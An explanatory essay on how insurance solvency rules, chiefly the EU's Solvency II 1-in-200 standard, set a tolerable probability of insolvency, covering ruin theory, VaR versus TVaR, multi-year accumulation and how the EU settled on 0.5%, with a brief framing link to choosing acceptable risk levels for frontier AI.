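# Choosing a tolerable probability of insolvency: insurance solvency standards and what they imply for AI risk limits

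## Insurer insolvency and the capital held against it

Insurance solvency rules fix how much capital an insurer must hold so that it can pay its policyholders' claims. An insurer is insolvent, or ruined, when its assets are worth less than its obligations to policyholders. Since 2016 insurers in the European Union have followed the Solvency II regime. Solvency II sets its main capital requirement so that an insurer holding exactly that amount has a 0.5% chance of becoming insolvent within a year. The preamble to the law states the aim as ensuring that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases".

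Lawmakers chose the 0.5%. They could have chosen 0.1% and made insurers hold more capital, or 2% and let them hold less. An actuary can calculate the capital needed for each of these probabilities, but that calculation can't determine which probability to aim for. *Theory of Solvency Regulation in the Property and Casualty Insurance Industry* (Munch and Smallwood, 1981) described the target in earlier capital studies as "some small arbitrarily chosen level". Insurance regulators have already made their choice publicly, as a specific number. Anyone who proposes an acceptable probability of catastrophe from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has to make the same kind of choice.

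### The balance sheet

Suppose an insurer sells one-year policies on houses. Its owners have put in €30 million. Customers pay €100 million in premiums on 1 January, and the insurer invests the whole €130 million in bonds, which are its assets. Its liabilities are its promises to pay claims, and these also need a value.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which created Solvency II, that value is the insurer's technical provisions. One of their two parts is the best estimate, the probability-weighted average of all future payments on the policies, with later payments discounted at the risk-free interest rate. It includes no margin above that average. Suppose it comes to €97 million.

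The risk margin raises the total to the amount another insurer would want for taking over the policies. No insurer would take them over for €97 million, because it would have to hold capital against them until it had settled the last claim, and investors want a higher return on that capital than the risk-free rate. The risk margin covers that extra return, which is set at the same rate for every insurer. If the rate were 5% and the policies needed €30 million of capital in the first year, €20 million in the second and €10 million in the third, the risk margin would be about €3 million.

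Technical provisions are therefore €100 million. The €30 million left over is the insurer's own funds, which is the directive's term for its capital. (Some loans count as own funds too, if the lenders have agreed to wait for repayment until policyholders have had their money.)

Suppose the year goes badly. For simplicity, the investments earn nothing, and the insurer knows the final cost of its claims by December, so it no longer needs a risk margin.

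| Final cost of claims (€ million) | Assets | Left for the owners | Unpaid to policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, as expected | 130 | 33 | 0 |
| 120 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 140 | 130 | 0 | 10 |

If claims come to €120 million, the owners lose two-thirds of their stake and every policyholder gets paid. At €140 million, the insurer is insolvent. The owners lose everything they put in, and policyholders receive about 93 cents for each euro due to them, unless a guarantee scheme, usually funded by other insurers, makes up the difference. The insurer becomes insolvent when claims exceed €130 million, about a third above the best estimate. Lower claims can also make it insolvent if its investments lose money. If claims came to €115 million in a year when investments lost €20 million, the insurer would be €5 million short, though it could have survived either loss alone.

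Real claims often stay open for years, which is when the risk margin matters. An insurer whose own funds have just fallen to zero still has assets equal to its technical provisions, which include the risk margin. On paper, that is enough to pay another insurer to take over the policies.

All of this depends on the best estimate. If the actuaries had put it at €97 million when the right figure was €110 million, the insurer would have reported own funds of €30 million while having €17 million.

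### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

Policyholders pay premiums months before the insurer may have to pay a claim, or as much as forty years before with life insurance, so they have already paid by the time they learn that the insurer was weak. Munch and Smallwood base the case for solvency regulation on the difficulty of comparing insurers' finances.

Limited liability makes it worse, because owners who take more risk keep the gains and pass on part of the losses. In the example, claims of €140 million and claims of €240 million cost the owners the same €30 million, and policyholders bear the rest. Buyers who could see this would pay less for their policies, but most cannot. Plantin and Rochet, in *When Insurers Go Bust*, call policyholders the "bankers" of an insurance company, since their premiums finance it. A bank that had lent the €100 million the householders paid in premiums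 would read the accounts and attach conditions to the loan. Policyholders are too dispersed to do that, so it may be efficient for them to delegate the monitoring to a public authority. The Society of Actuaries' *Solvency Regulation of Insurance Companies* points out that policyholders respond less to signs of trouble when a government guarantee protects them.

Rees, Gravelle and Wambach (1999) argued in *Regulation of Insurance Markets* that this does not justify a capital standard, because fully informed buyers would make one unnecessary. In their model, the buyer dislikes risk, so she will pay more than her expected loss from default to avoid the risk of default. The insurer can remove that risk by adding capital. Capital earns the same riskless return inside the insurer as elsewhere, so adding it costs the owners nothing, and the insurer profits most by holding enough to cover the largest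 possible claims. On this view, a regulator need only tell buyers the true risk of insolvency.

The argument from Rees and colleagues depends on capital being free. Solvency II has a risk margin because investors charge extra for capital, and given that charge, even a perfectly informed buyer might prefer a cheaper policy with a small chance of default. Rees and colleagues cite earlier work in which costly capital could lead an insurer to offer less than full protection. Their argument also requires a known ceiling on claims. It is still a good case for publishing insolvency risks, but a weaker one for expecting publication to reduce them to zero. The regulator would also have to calculate each insurer's probability of insolvency before publishing it, and the mathematics for that is older than any of these rules.

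### The probability of ruin

Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary who ran insurance companies for four decades, described an insurer's total claims as a random process in his 1903 doctoral thesis. In 1926 he turned to the probability of ruin. Englund and Martin-Löf write in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar* that his notation was so individual that many scholars gave up trying to read him. The mathematician Harald Cramér deciphered Lundberg's work and turned it into a coherent theory, which he set out in monographs in 1930 and 1955.

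The model follows one quantity, the insurer's surplus. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, a set of university lecture notes, it is

$$U(t) = u + ct - S(t)$$

Here $U(t)$ is the surplus at time $t$, $u$ is the insurer's starting capital, $c$ is the premium income per year, received at a steady rate, and $S(t)$ is the total of all claims up to time $t$. Claims arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average of $\lambda$ a year, and each costs a random amount with mean $\mu$. Ruin happens the first time $U(t)$ drops below zero. The ruin probability $\psi(u)$ is the chance that this ever happens to an insurer with starting capital $u$.

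Premiums have to exceed average claims, so the model sets $c = (1+\theta)\lambda\mu$, where the loading $\theta$ is a positive number such as 0.1 for a 10% margin. Without a loading, eventual ruin is certain whatever the starting capital, a condition that appears in the set-up of *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019). With one, Lundberg's bound holds:

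$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru}$$

The letter $e$ stands for the constant 2.718…, and $R$, the adjustment coefficient, measures how safe the business is. It is the positive solution of

$$E\left[e^{RX}\right] = 1 + (1+\theta)\mu R$$

where $X$ is the size of a single claim and $E$ denotes the average. A higher loading raises $R$. More variable claims lower it.

The equation for $R$ gives the one positive value that keeps the average of $e^{-RU(t)}$ constant over time. This quantity starts at $e^{-Ru}$, so its average stays there. It is never negative, and at ruin, when $U(t)$ is below zero, it is greater than 1. The probability of ruin is therefore at most $e^{-Ru}$, because a higher probability would raise the average above $e^{-Ru}$.

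For claims whose sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and few large, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk theory* entry has an exact formula:

$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+\theta}\, e^{-\theta u / (\mu(1+\theta))}$$

With a 10% loading, an insurer that starts with no capital has a 91% chance of eventual ruin. Capital worth 25 average claims cuts that to 9.4%, 50 to about 1%, and 100 to 0.01%. Each additional 25 claims' worth of capital divides the probability by almost ten, but no amount brings it to zero. Prices matter as much as capital. With capital worth 50 average claims, doubling the loading to 20% cuts the chance of ruin from about 1% to 0.02%. These figures cover all future time, so the chance of ruin within any single year is smaller.

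Chen notes that the model leaves out expenses, investment income, delays in paying claims, and reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Two other gaps directly affect how much to trust a ruin probability.

One concerns very large claims. The bound requires the average of $e^{RX}$ to be finite for some positive $R$. No such $R$ exists if the probability of a large loss falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The exponential bound then fails, and each extra euro of capital reduces the probability of insolvency by less than the figures above suggest.

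The other assumption is that claims are independent. If one house fire doesn't affect the chance of another, a larger insurer can predict its average claim more closely, and its risk per policy shrinks. Munch and Smallwood let claims move together in their own model, which also covers an insurer that is unsure of the true claims distribution. In that model, the variability of the average claim may not disappear as the insurer grows. They also objected to treating the risk of insolvency as outside the insurer's control. Managers set prices, investments and capital with the owners' interests in mind, so they partly choose the probability of insolvency, and a new rule will change their choice.

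### From fixed percentages to a stated probability

The European rules that came before Solvency II stated no probability at all. They dated from 1973 for non-life insurers and 1979 for life insurers, and they tied capital to a few accounting totals. O’Brien (2006), in *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union*, gives the percentages. A non-life insurer had to hold the larger of two sums:

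- 26% of the first €10 million of premiums and 23% of the rest
- 18% of the first €7 million of claims, averaged over several years, and 16% of the rest

Life insurers had to hold, broadly, 4% of their liabilities plus 0.3% of the sum at risk, which is the amount payable on death beyond what the insurer had already set aside. Reinsurance reduced the requirement, and an absolute minimum applied.

For the house insurer, the premium test gives €23.3 million and the claims test about €15.7 million, so it would have needed the higher figure, €23.3 million. The requirement would have been the same if the insurer had moved all its money from bonds into shares, or if every house it covered stood on one flood plain. Cutting prices would have lowered the requirement by reducing premiums, although in Lundberg's model a price cut makes ruin more likely.

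The life insurance rule had a related flaw. It set capital as a percentage of liabilities, so an insurer that understated its liabilities also lowered its capital requirement. Equitable Life, the fourth-largest life insurer in the United Kingdom in 1997, had sold many policies with a guaranteed option to convert savings into a pension. O'Brien recounts that it left those options out of its liabilities, even when customers stood to gain by using them. It later came close to failing. Other British insurers complained of the opposite problem. After share prices fell in 2000–03, their cautious liability estimates made them look weaker than they were, and nobody knew by how much.

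That confusion helps to explain why Solvency II begins with a best estimate that contains no cushion. A regulator must know where a buffer starts before attaching a probability to it, and the old percentages provided no such baseline. Rees and colleagues called them "rules of thumb arrived at by committee decision" and noted a debate over whether they were adequate or excessive. Nobody could settle that debate without saying how often insurers should be allowed to fail.

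Regulators could also replace fixed ratios with something short of a stated probability of insolvency. O'Brien (2010), in *Insurance Regulation and the Global Financial Crisis*, describes two such methods. The United States uses risk-based capital, which applies a longer and more detailed list of factors to an insurer's exposures. A regulator can also describe a set of bad scenarios, such as a 25% fall in share prices, and require enough capital to survive the worst of them, without saying how likely any of them is.

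The EU based its capital requirement on an explicit probability. Solvency II replaced 14 older directives on 1 January 2016, and *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), defines the new requirement. An insurer must hold capital equal to the value-at-risk of its own funds at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, which is the loss it should exceed in only 0.5% of possible years. The calculation must include insurance, market, credit and operational risks, so the house insurer would now need more capital if it swapped its bonds for shares. For existing policies, the capital covers only unexpected losses, since technical provisions cover the expected ones.

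## What the probability refers to: event, risk measure and time horizon

Besides the 0.5% probability, the EU's capital requirement for insurers specifies what counts as failure (a loss larger than the insurer's own funds), the risk measure (value-at-risk) and the time horizon (one year). Changing any of these would change how much capital the same 0.5% requires and how well it protects policyholders.

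### What counts as failure

The preamble to the Solvency II directive states the European Union's aim in two ways, as one ruin in 200 cases and as a probability of at least 99.5% that insurers will be able to meet their obligations "over the following 12 months". The drafters treated these as alternatives, but an insurer can be insolvent and still meet its obligations for the next 12 months. For example, a life insurer might have promised pensions worth €1 billion today, of which it must pay €30 million this year. If its assets fall to €900 million, it is insolvent, but it can still pay this year's pensions and those of many years to come.

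The binding article, which EIOPA reproduces, defines failure by the balance sheet. It applies value-at-risk to own funds, so an insurer fails once its assets no longer cover its technical provisions, including the risk margin. With assets of €98 million, the house insurer would have failed this test, even though it could have paid its best estimate of €97 million.

The same article limits which causes of failure count. The capital requirement only has to cover risks that insurers can quantify. Operational risk includes legal risks but excludes strategic decisions and damage to reputation. The 0.5% therefore leaves out, for example, the chance that an insurer fails because it bought a badly run competitor. As a result, an insurer that holds exactly the required capital has a total chance of failure somewhat above 0.5%, even if it calculates everything correctly.

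*Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), a circular from the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, assumes that an insurer follows its business plan for a year and then stops selling policies. The insurer should have a high probability of being able to meet its existing obligations from that point. The EU rule instead assumes that the insurer continues as a going concern, so its capital must also cover the business it expects to write over the next 12 months.

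The Swiss test measures the insurer's position at the end of the year. An insurer whose capital drops below zero in June and recovers by December passes, but counts as ruined in Lundberg's model. If capital moves up and down in small random steps with no trend, it is twice as likely to touch zero during the year as to finish below zero, because once it reaches zero it is equally likely to end the year above or below. A 0.5% chance of insolvency at the end of the year would then mean a 1% chance at some point during it.

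### Value-at-risk and tail value-at-risk

To write value-at-risk (VaR) as a formula, let $L$ be the fall in an insurer's own funds over the year and $\alpha$ the confidence level, which is 0.995 under Solvency II. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le 1-\alpha\}$$

This is the smallest amount of capital that leaves a chance of at most $1-\alpha$ of a larger loss. Tail value-at-risk (TVaR), which Swiss regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss across the outcomes beyond the confidence level:

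$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

The Canton of Lucerne's *Risikotragendes Kapital*, a Swiss cantonal rule on risk-bearing capital, gives an example in which an insurer simulates 300,000 years and averages the worst 0.5% of the results, or 1,500 years, to get the TVaR. The VaR is the least severe of those 1,500 results, so the others could be ten times worse without changing it.

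Two insurers can have the same probability of insolvency but very different losses when they fail. For example, Insurers A and B each have capital of 100. In 99.5% of years, their losses follow the same pattern and never exceed 100, though they sometimes reach it. In the other 0.5% of years, Insurer A loses 110 and Insurer B loses 1,000.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 100 |
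| Probability of ruin in a year | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss in a ruinous year | 110 | 1,000 |
| Unpaid claims in a ruinous year | 10 | 900 |
| Expected unpaid claims per year | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 99.5% VaR | 100 | 100 |
| 99.5% TVaR | 110 | 1,000 |

Expected unpaid claims are the chance of ruin multiplied by the shortfall, so B's policyholders can expect to lose ninety times as much as A's. Both insurers exactly meet a 99.5% VaR standard, but a TVaR standard at the same level would require A to raise another 10 and B another 900. *What is a 1-in-200?* (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), a paper by a working party of actuaries, also points out that two companies can have the same 1-in-200 loss but different average losses beyond it.

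VaR can also discourage insurers from pooling risks, which is one of the criticisms in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for life insurance companies* (Boonen, 2015). Take two independent policies, each with a 0.4% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costing nothing. Ignoring premiums, the 99.5% VaR of each policy is zero, because the chance of a claim is below 0.5%. If one company holds both, the chance of at least one claim is about 0.8%, and the VaR is 100. Merging two companies that each hold one policy would therefore raise the capital required from zero to 100. TVaR avoids this problem, because pooling the policies reduces the capital required from 160 (80 for each) to about 100.

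TVaR doesn't cap losses either. If B's ruinous years were split evenly between losses of 110 and 1,890, their average would still be 1,000. Capital of 1,000 would then leave 890 of claims unpaid in one year out of 400. TVaR also depends on the size of the rarest losses, which insurers know least about. According to Boonen, the EU's supervisors acknowledged TVaR's theoretical advantages in 2006, but lawmakers later chose VaR.

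When two regulators use different measures, the one with the lower percentage may have the stricter standard. FINMA's circular sets the Swiss test at 99% TVaR unless FINMA announces another level. The capital requirement therefore depends on the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which is worse than the loss an insurer exceeds once in a century. FINMA's public fact sheet *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) describes the test as surviving a "once-in-a-century negative event". Comparing that phrase with the EU's once in 200 years would wrongly suggest that the Swiss accept twice the risk.

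How much worse depends on the distribution of losses. The table compares a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a heavy-tailed one in which the chance of a loss above $x$ is $1/x^2$.

| Distribution of losses | Capital at 99.5% VaR | Capital at 99% TVaR | Chance of ruin with the TVaR capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations | 2.58 | 2.67 | 0.38%, or 1 in 260 |
| Heavy-tailed, in units of $x$ | 14.1 | 20 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

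The Swiss measure is slightly stricter than the EU rule for the normal distribution and much stricter for the heavy-tailed one, but it is laxer for some insurers. Suppose that A and B both lose 80 on average in the next-worst 0.5% of years. The 99% TVaR averages the losses in those years with the losses in the ruinous ones, so A needs capital of 95, which is less than under the EU rule, and B needs 540, which is more than five times its EU requirement.

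Boonen compared VaR and TVaR for a fictitious insurer that had promised pensions to 100,000 men and invested a quarter of its assets in shares and the rest in government bonds. A TVaR level of about 98.8% gave the same total capital requirement as VaR at 99.5%, so TVaR at 99% would have required more capital. At lower confidence levels, switching from VaR to TVaR also increased the relative requirement for customers living longer than expected and reduced that for falling share prices.

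### Three readings of "1-in-200"

People often restate 0.5% as "1 in 200" because it's easier to picture. Heath and colleagues found people using "1 in 200" with three different meanings, which they label by years, companies and chance.

If the probability is read as a frequency over years, an insurer holds enough capital to withstand the events of 199 of the next 200 years. Underwriters think this way when they price reinsurance. If they expect a loss once every ten years, they charge at least 10% of the maximum payout each year. Heath and colleagues point out that these estimates depend on personal experience. An underwriter who suffers a major loss in the first year may start to expect one every five years, while a luckier colleague may start to expect losses less often.

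Two centuries is also too long for conditions to stay comparable. Heath and colleagues ask whether anyone in 1809, almost a century before the first aeroplane flight, could have imagined the attacks on the World Trade Center. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects similarly to the EU benchmark, noting that storms have become more intense and legal systems have changed since the Napoleonic Wars. The standard therefore cannot be read as a forecast for the next 200 years. A statement about the coming year can still be correct even if the same conditions never return, but these changes make it harder to support with historical evidence.

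One way to interpret a 0.5% annual probability of insolvency is that one in 200 equally well-capitalised insurers will fail over the next year. This interpretation is weak because insurers can fail together. Imagine a market of 2,000 insurers that all meet the same standard, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year. An average of ten fail per year, whether or not their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, about ten insurers fail in a typical year, and a year with none is extremely rare. If they all depend on the same financial shock, none may fail for a very long time, and then all 2,000 fail at once.

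Heath and colleagues, writing just after the 2008 banking crisis, say that a 1-in-200 event will probably change how companies depend on one another, so a regulator can't work out the risk of joint failure from how companies behave in normal years. A government that cares about many insurers failing together needs a limit on that risk as well as a limit for each insurer.

Heath and colleagues favour interpreting the standard as a probability, so that each company holds enough capital to have a 199 in 200 chance of surviving the next year. This lets an insurer account for current conditions that an average over two centuries would hide, such as investors having become unwilling to supply new capital. Heath and colleagues accept that the probability remains difficult to estimate.

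They also warn against two looser descriptions. Some companies aim to survive a "reasonably foreseeable" bad event. Living memory covers 60 to 80 years and working memory 20 to 40, so people asked for such an event are more likely to describe a one-in-20-year event. Other companies look for the largest single loss with a 0.5% probability. That's a useful check on a model, but insolvency usually follows a combination of losses, like the claims and investment losses that together made the house insurer insolvent.

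### How a yearly probability accumulates

A policyholder who stays with an insurer for decades faces the risk of its failure every year. If the chance of failure in one year is $p$, the chance of surviving that year is $1-p$. The chance of surviving $n$ years in a row is $(1-p)^n$, provided that $p$ stays the same and each year is independent of the others. The chance of failing at some point in those years is therefore

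$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Yearly probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |

The probability of failure over $n$ years is close to $n$ times the annual probability $p$ when the period is short, but falls below that when it is long, because an insurer can fail only once. At 0.5% a year, an insurer has a 37% chance of lasting 200 years, so "1 in 200" doesn't mean that failure is certain in that time.

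Someone who buys a pension policy at 25 and starts drawing it at 65 faces an 18% chance that the insurer fails in between, if the insurer always holds exactly the minimum capital the EU requires. To reduce that to 0.5% over the forty years, a regulator would have to set the yearly probability at about 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. The EU's choice of a one-year period made the probability look small to people whose policies last much longer.

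A constant annual probability assumes that the insurer begins every year with exactly the required capital, so it would have to raise money after each bad year and pay out the surplus after each good one. The European Union requires insurers to recalculate the requirement at least once a year and monitor it continuously, but a weakened insurer may struggle to find investors. Suppose an insurer's losses follow a normal distribution and it starts with the required 2.58 standard deviations of capital. If it loses one standard deviation in the first year and can't replace it, its chance of failing in the next year rises from 0.5% to almost 6%.

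That example also breaks the assumption of independence, because one bad year makes the next more dangerous. A recession that lasts several years does the same. The calculation can allow for this by replacing $p$ with a separate probability for each year, the chance of failing in year $t$ given survival until then, which gives

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Uncertainty about $p$ can lower the long-run probability of failure. Suppose a regulator thinks an insurer's true yearly probability of failure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is 0.5%, but the chance of failure within 200 years is about 51%, compared with 63% if the yearly probability were known to be 0.5%.

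A one-year test also covers payments due later, because insurers revalue all their obligations at the end of the year. If new evidence shows that pensioners will live longer, a life insurer must recognise the cost of all the additional payments at once, even though it will make them over decades. The test is weaker against problems that emerge slowly, since each year's loss may look harmless even when the total over ten years would ruin the company.

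Under Article 122 of the directive, EU insurers that use their own models may depart from the standard combination and choose a different time period or risk measure, provided they show their supervisor that policyholders get an equivalent level of protection (Faiz and Cadoni, *The Calibration Standards*). For example, if the probability of insolvency is the same each year and the years are independent, a 97.5% chance of surviving five years is the same standard as a 99.5% chance of surviving one. Without the time periods, the five-year standard would look five times as risky, because it allows a 2.5% chance of insolvency rather than 0.5%.

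### How current regimes compare

The newest standard in the table below covers insurance groups that operate across borders. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, adopted it in December 2024. IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard* (2024) sets the target at 99.5% VaR over one year, applied to adverse changes in a group's capital.

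Switzerland's revised insurance rules took effect on 1 January 2024 (FINMA, 2024). The federal government kept tail value at risk (TVaR) as the risk measure in the new ordinance. Under this measure, insurers must hold enough capital that their net assets after 12 months, averaged over the worst outcomes, are not negative.

| Regime | Event counted as failure | Measure and confidence level | Period |
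|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (EU) | Losses use up own funds | VaR, 99.5% | One year |
| Swiss Solvency Test | Average net assets in the worst outcomes are negative | TVaR, 99% | One year |
| Insurance Capital Standard (international groups) | Losses use up the group's capital | VaR, 99.5% | One year |
| Canada | Assets no longer cover obligations to policyholders | TVaR, 99% | One year |
| Australia | Assets no longer cover obligations to policyholders | VaR, 99.5% | One year |
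| United States, risk-based capital | No single event stated | No single probability stated | None stated |
| Dutch pension funds, under rules that a 2023 law is phasing out | Assets fall below the value of promised pensions | VaR, 97.5% | One year |

Ranking these regimes by their percentages would be a mistake, because the Swiss and Canadian figures use a different measure from the others. FINMA calls the principles of the Swiss test equivalent to those of Solvency II in its online guide, *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, despite the lower Swiss percentage. The United States has no stated percentage to rank.

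Regulators with the same target can set different capital requirements, because each has to estimate how large a 1-in-200 change would be. The IAIS notes in a separate calibration document that its standard and the EU's Solvency II share the same target. For the risk that customers live longer than expected, the IAIS makes insurers assume a permanent 17.5% fall in death rates, whereas Boonen gives the EU's standard assumption as 20%.

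The standards also differ in whether they apply to individual insurers or only to whole groups. The IAIS applies its test to an entire group, so a group can pass while one of its subsidiaries is short of capital. Solvency II and the Swiss test apply to individual insurers as well as groups. A policyholder's contract is with an individual insurer, so the percentage for the group may be a poor measure of how safe that contract is.

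The minimum alone can't show which country's insurers are safer, because insurers often hold far more capital than the minimum. In a 2025 review of Swiss insurance supervision, the IMF reported that insurers held 254% of the required capital on average in 2023. In the heavy-tailed example above, holding 254% of the Swiss requirement would cut the yearly chance of ruin from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 2,600.

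Policyholders may also have protection that the probability of insolvency doesn't reflect. Swiss insurers must set aside "tied assets", mainly lower-risk investments, and if an insurer goes into liquidation, the proceeds from these assets go to its policyholders. The IMF put tied assets at 113% of the required amount in 2023. Two countries could therefore accept the same probability of insolvency but leave policyholders with very different losses when an insurer fails.

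Dutch pension funds have the lowest percentage in the table, 97.5%. This standard allows a 2.5% chance each year that a fund's assets fall below the value of its promised pensions, five times the chance the EU allows for insurers. But a fund with a shortfall can stay open and, as a last resort, reduce the pensions it pays, in which case each member may lose only a few per cent of their pension.

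## How the European Union chose 0.5% a year

The European Union's 0.5% figure first appeared in the Solvency II project in July 2005 as a working hypothesis, and lawmakers adopted it unchanged in 2009. The official justification compares insurers' capital with credit ratings and reports a trial in which most insurers already held enough capital to meet the standard. It doesn't estimate what policyholders lose when insurers fail, or how much more they would pay for insurance under a stricter standard.

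### Two reports without a number

Solvency II began in 2000 as a review by the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws. The Commission sought advice from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, on how supervisors should judge an insurer's finances. KPMG's *Study into the methodologies to assess the overall financial position* (2002) recommended replacing the old fixed percentages with capital requirements that reflect the risks each insurer takes. It also recommended that supervisors review how insurers manage those risks and that insurers disclose more to the public. A follow-up paper, *Design of a future prudential supervisory system*, kept this three-part structure.

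KPMG did not recommend a specific probability of insolvency. It wrote that regulators would have to decide how much of the range of possible outcomes insurers should be able to withstand.

KPMG also considered whether supervisors could use the work of rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's, which grade insurers' financial strength. One agency's capital model covered more risks than the EU's old rules, but KPMG called the choice of factors in it "subjective and arbitrary". Insurers often pay for their own ratings, which may create a conflict of interest, and the same letter grade can mean different things at different agencies. KPMG concluded that a supervisor shouldn't rely on ratings alone.

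The International Actuarial Association's *A Global Framework for Insurer Solvency Assessment* (2004) came closer to naming a figure. A working party of actuaries wrote it to help the IAIS develop a global standard. They proposed that each country's supervisors choose a confidence level and then work out the capital needed to reach it. Their example was a confidence level "such as 99%" over about a year. If that means 99% VaR, it would allow twice the risk of insolvency that the EU later accepted. But the actuaries thought TVaR suited insurance better in many situations, and a 99% TVaR standard is about as strict as the EU's, or stricter, for the loss distributions compared earlier.

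The practical argument for a one-year period was that a supervisor takes roughly a year to act. An insurer's accounts reach the supervisor months after the date they describe. The supervisor then needs more months to analyse them, give orders and, if necessary, take away the insurer's licence. Meanwhile, the insurer can keep selling policies. One year is a poor measure of how long a policyholder needs protection, which for a pension may be forty years.

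The International Actuarial Association's working party also looked at rating agencies. It found their records of past defaults helpful, but didn't believe a solvency standard could be linked directly to ratings, partly because the agencies use different methods.

### From a British rule to a working hypothesis

O'Brien recounts that the United Kingdom changed its solvency rules at the end of 2004, years before Solvency II was ready. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, told insurers to assess how much capital they needed for their own risks, at a level comparable to 99.5% confidence over one year.

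The European Commission had by then decided to base its capital requirement on a probability of ruin and a time horizon, but had not set either. In July 2005 it put the same 99.5% over one year into its consultation framework. When it later explained the choice, it cited the actuaries' report and advice from the committee of EU insurance supervisors (CEIOPS), but not the British rule. British officials were active in the project, and one of them, Paul Sharma, had chaired the EU supervisors' joint study of insurance supervision in 2002. The matching figures suggest that the EU borrowed the number from Britain, but don't prove it.

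### Three options, one of them with a number

The European Commission gave its reasons in July 2007, when it published the draft directive. Annex B9 of its *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007), on the probability of ruin, starts from the premise that some insurers will fail under any set of rules, "no matter how strict", a phrase that also appears in the actuaries' report. The Commission inferred that the confidence level had to be below 100%. That inference is sound, but a regulator who accepts it could still choose 90% or 99.99%.

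The Commission then compared three options:

- a 0.5% probability of ruin over one year
- a "more onerous" standard, with a higher capital requirement
- a "less onerous" standard, with a lower one

Only the first of the three options specified a probability. The European Commission used credit ratings to explain the other two. It wrote that a 99.5% standard "is believed to roughly correspond" to a BBB rating, but didn't say who believed this or on what evidence. In the Standard & Poor's system it cited, a BBB insurer had between 100% and 125% of the capital the agency considered necessary. A stricter standard would correspond to something like an A rating (125% to 150%), and a looser one to something like a BB rating (less than 100%).

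Those percentages depend on the agency's own view of how much capital is necessary, so they aren't independent evidence of how much is enough. The Commission also didn't check whether BBB insurers fail about once in 200 years. KPMG and the actuaries, both of whom the Commission cited in the same annex, had warned against relying on ratings. The Commission, however, used the rating only as a rough comparison and never proposed that an agency should set any insurer's capital. Still, the comparison was the only way its readers could tell how safe 0.5% was meant to be.

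The Commission also compared insurers with banks. EU banking rules required enough capital to cover credit and operational losses over one year with 99.9% confidence. That leaves a 0.1% chance of larger losses, a fifth of the 0.5% allowed to insurers. The Commission noted that the usual justification was financial stability. It described the banks' approach as the same philosophy with a different calibration, but did not explain why insurers should have the looser standard. A possible reason is that a failing bank does more damage to other firms than a failing insurer does, but the annex doesn't make that argument or estimate the difference.

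For losses on banks' short-term trading, the rule required capital of three times the loss at a 99% confidence level over ten days. Suppose that a bank's trading losses follow a normal distribution, that each ten-day period is independent of the last, and that the bank keeps the same investments for a year of 250 trading days. Its capital would then cover about 92% of one-year outcomes. A comparison with banking could therefore have supported a figure on either side of 99.5%. The calculation doesn't show that the rule was lax, because banks can usually sell these investments much sooner than that.

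### How the options scored

The Commission marked each option against three of the project's objectives. It gave one mark for effectiveness and one for efficiency, using 0, + and ++.

| Option | Harmonised, risk-sensitive rules | Policyholder protection | International competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% over one year | ++ and + | + and + | + and + |
| Stricter | ++ and 0 | ++ and 0 | 0 and 0 |
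| Looser | ++ and ++ | 0 and ++ | ++ and ++ |

The first mark in each cell is for effectiveness and the second for efficiency. The Commission didn't add up the marks. If it had, its conclusion would have been hard to defend, because the looser standard has ten plus signs, the 0.5% standard seven and the stricter standard four. All three have four plus signs for effectiveness, so the looser standard leads only because of its marks for efficiency. One of those marks is hard to understand, because the looser standard gets the lowest mark for its effectiveness in protecting policyholders but the highest for its efficiency in doing so.

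The Commission chose 0.5% because it struck "an appropriate balance" between protecting policyholders and helping EU insurers compete internationally. In the table, 0.5% is the only option with no score of zero. Avoiding zeros is a reasonable way to choose among three options if each objective matters too much to give up. But the Commission had defined the other two options only as more and less than 0.5%, so 0.5% was bound to be in the middle. If it had started from 0.2% or 1%, it could have filled in the same table and reached the same conclusion about that number.

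### The trial run

The Commission tested the figure on real balance sheets. In 2006 CEIOPS ran its second quantitative impact study, QIS2, in which insurers from 24 countries calculated what the proposed rules would require of them. The Commission said the results would help show whether 0.5% should go up or down. It didn't say in the annex what result would have led it to change the number.

The new requirement was one to three times the old one in life insurance and 2.5 to 4.5 times in non-life insurance. These ratios exaggerate the change, because the old rules also made many insurers hold extra capital that their accounts didn't show. Some countries recorded assets at their purchase price even if they had since risen in value. Many countries didn't allow insurers to discount future claims, which made their liabilities look larger.

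The European Commission therefore calculated a second, "effective" ratio, which added the hidden cushions to the old requirement before comparing it with the new one. Suppose the old rules required a non-life insurer to hold €20 million of capital and €200 million of technical provisions, and the new rules require €60 million of capital. The nominal ratio is 3. QIS2 found that discounting reduced non-life technical provisions by about 15%, which for this insurer is €30 million. Adding this to the old capital requirement gives €50 million, so the effective ratio is only 1.2.

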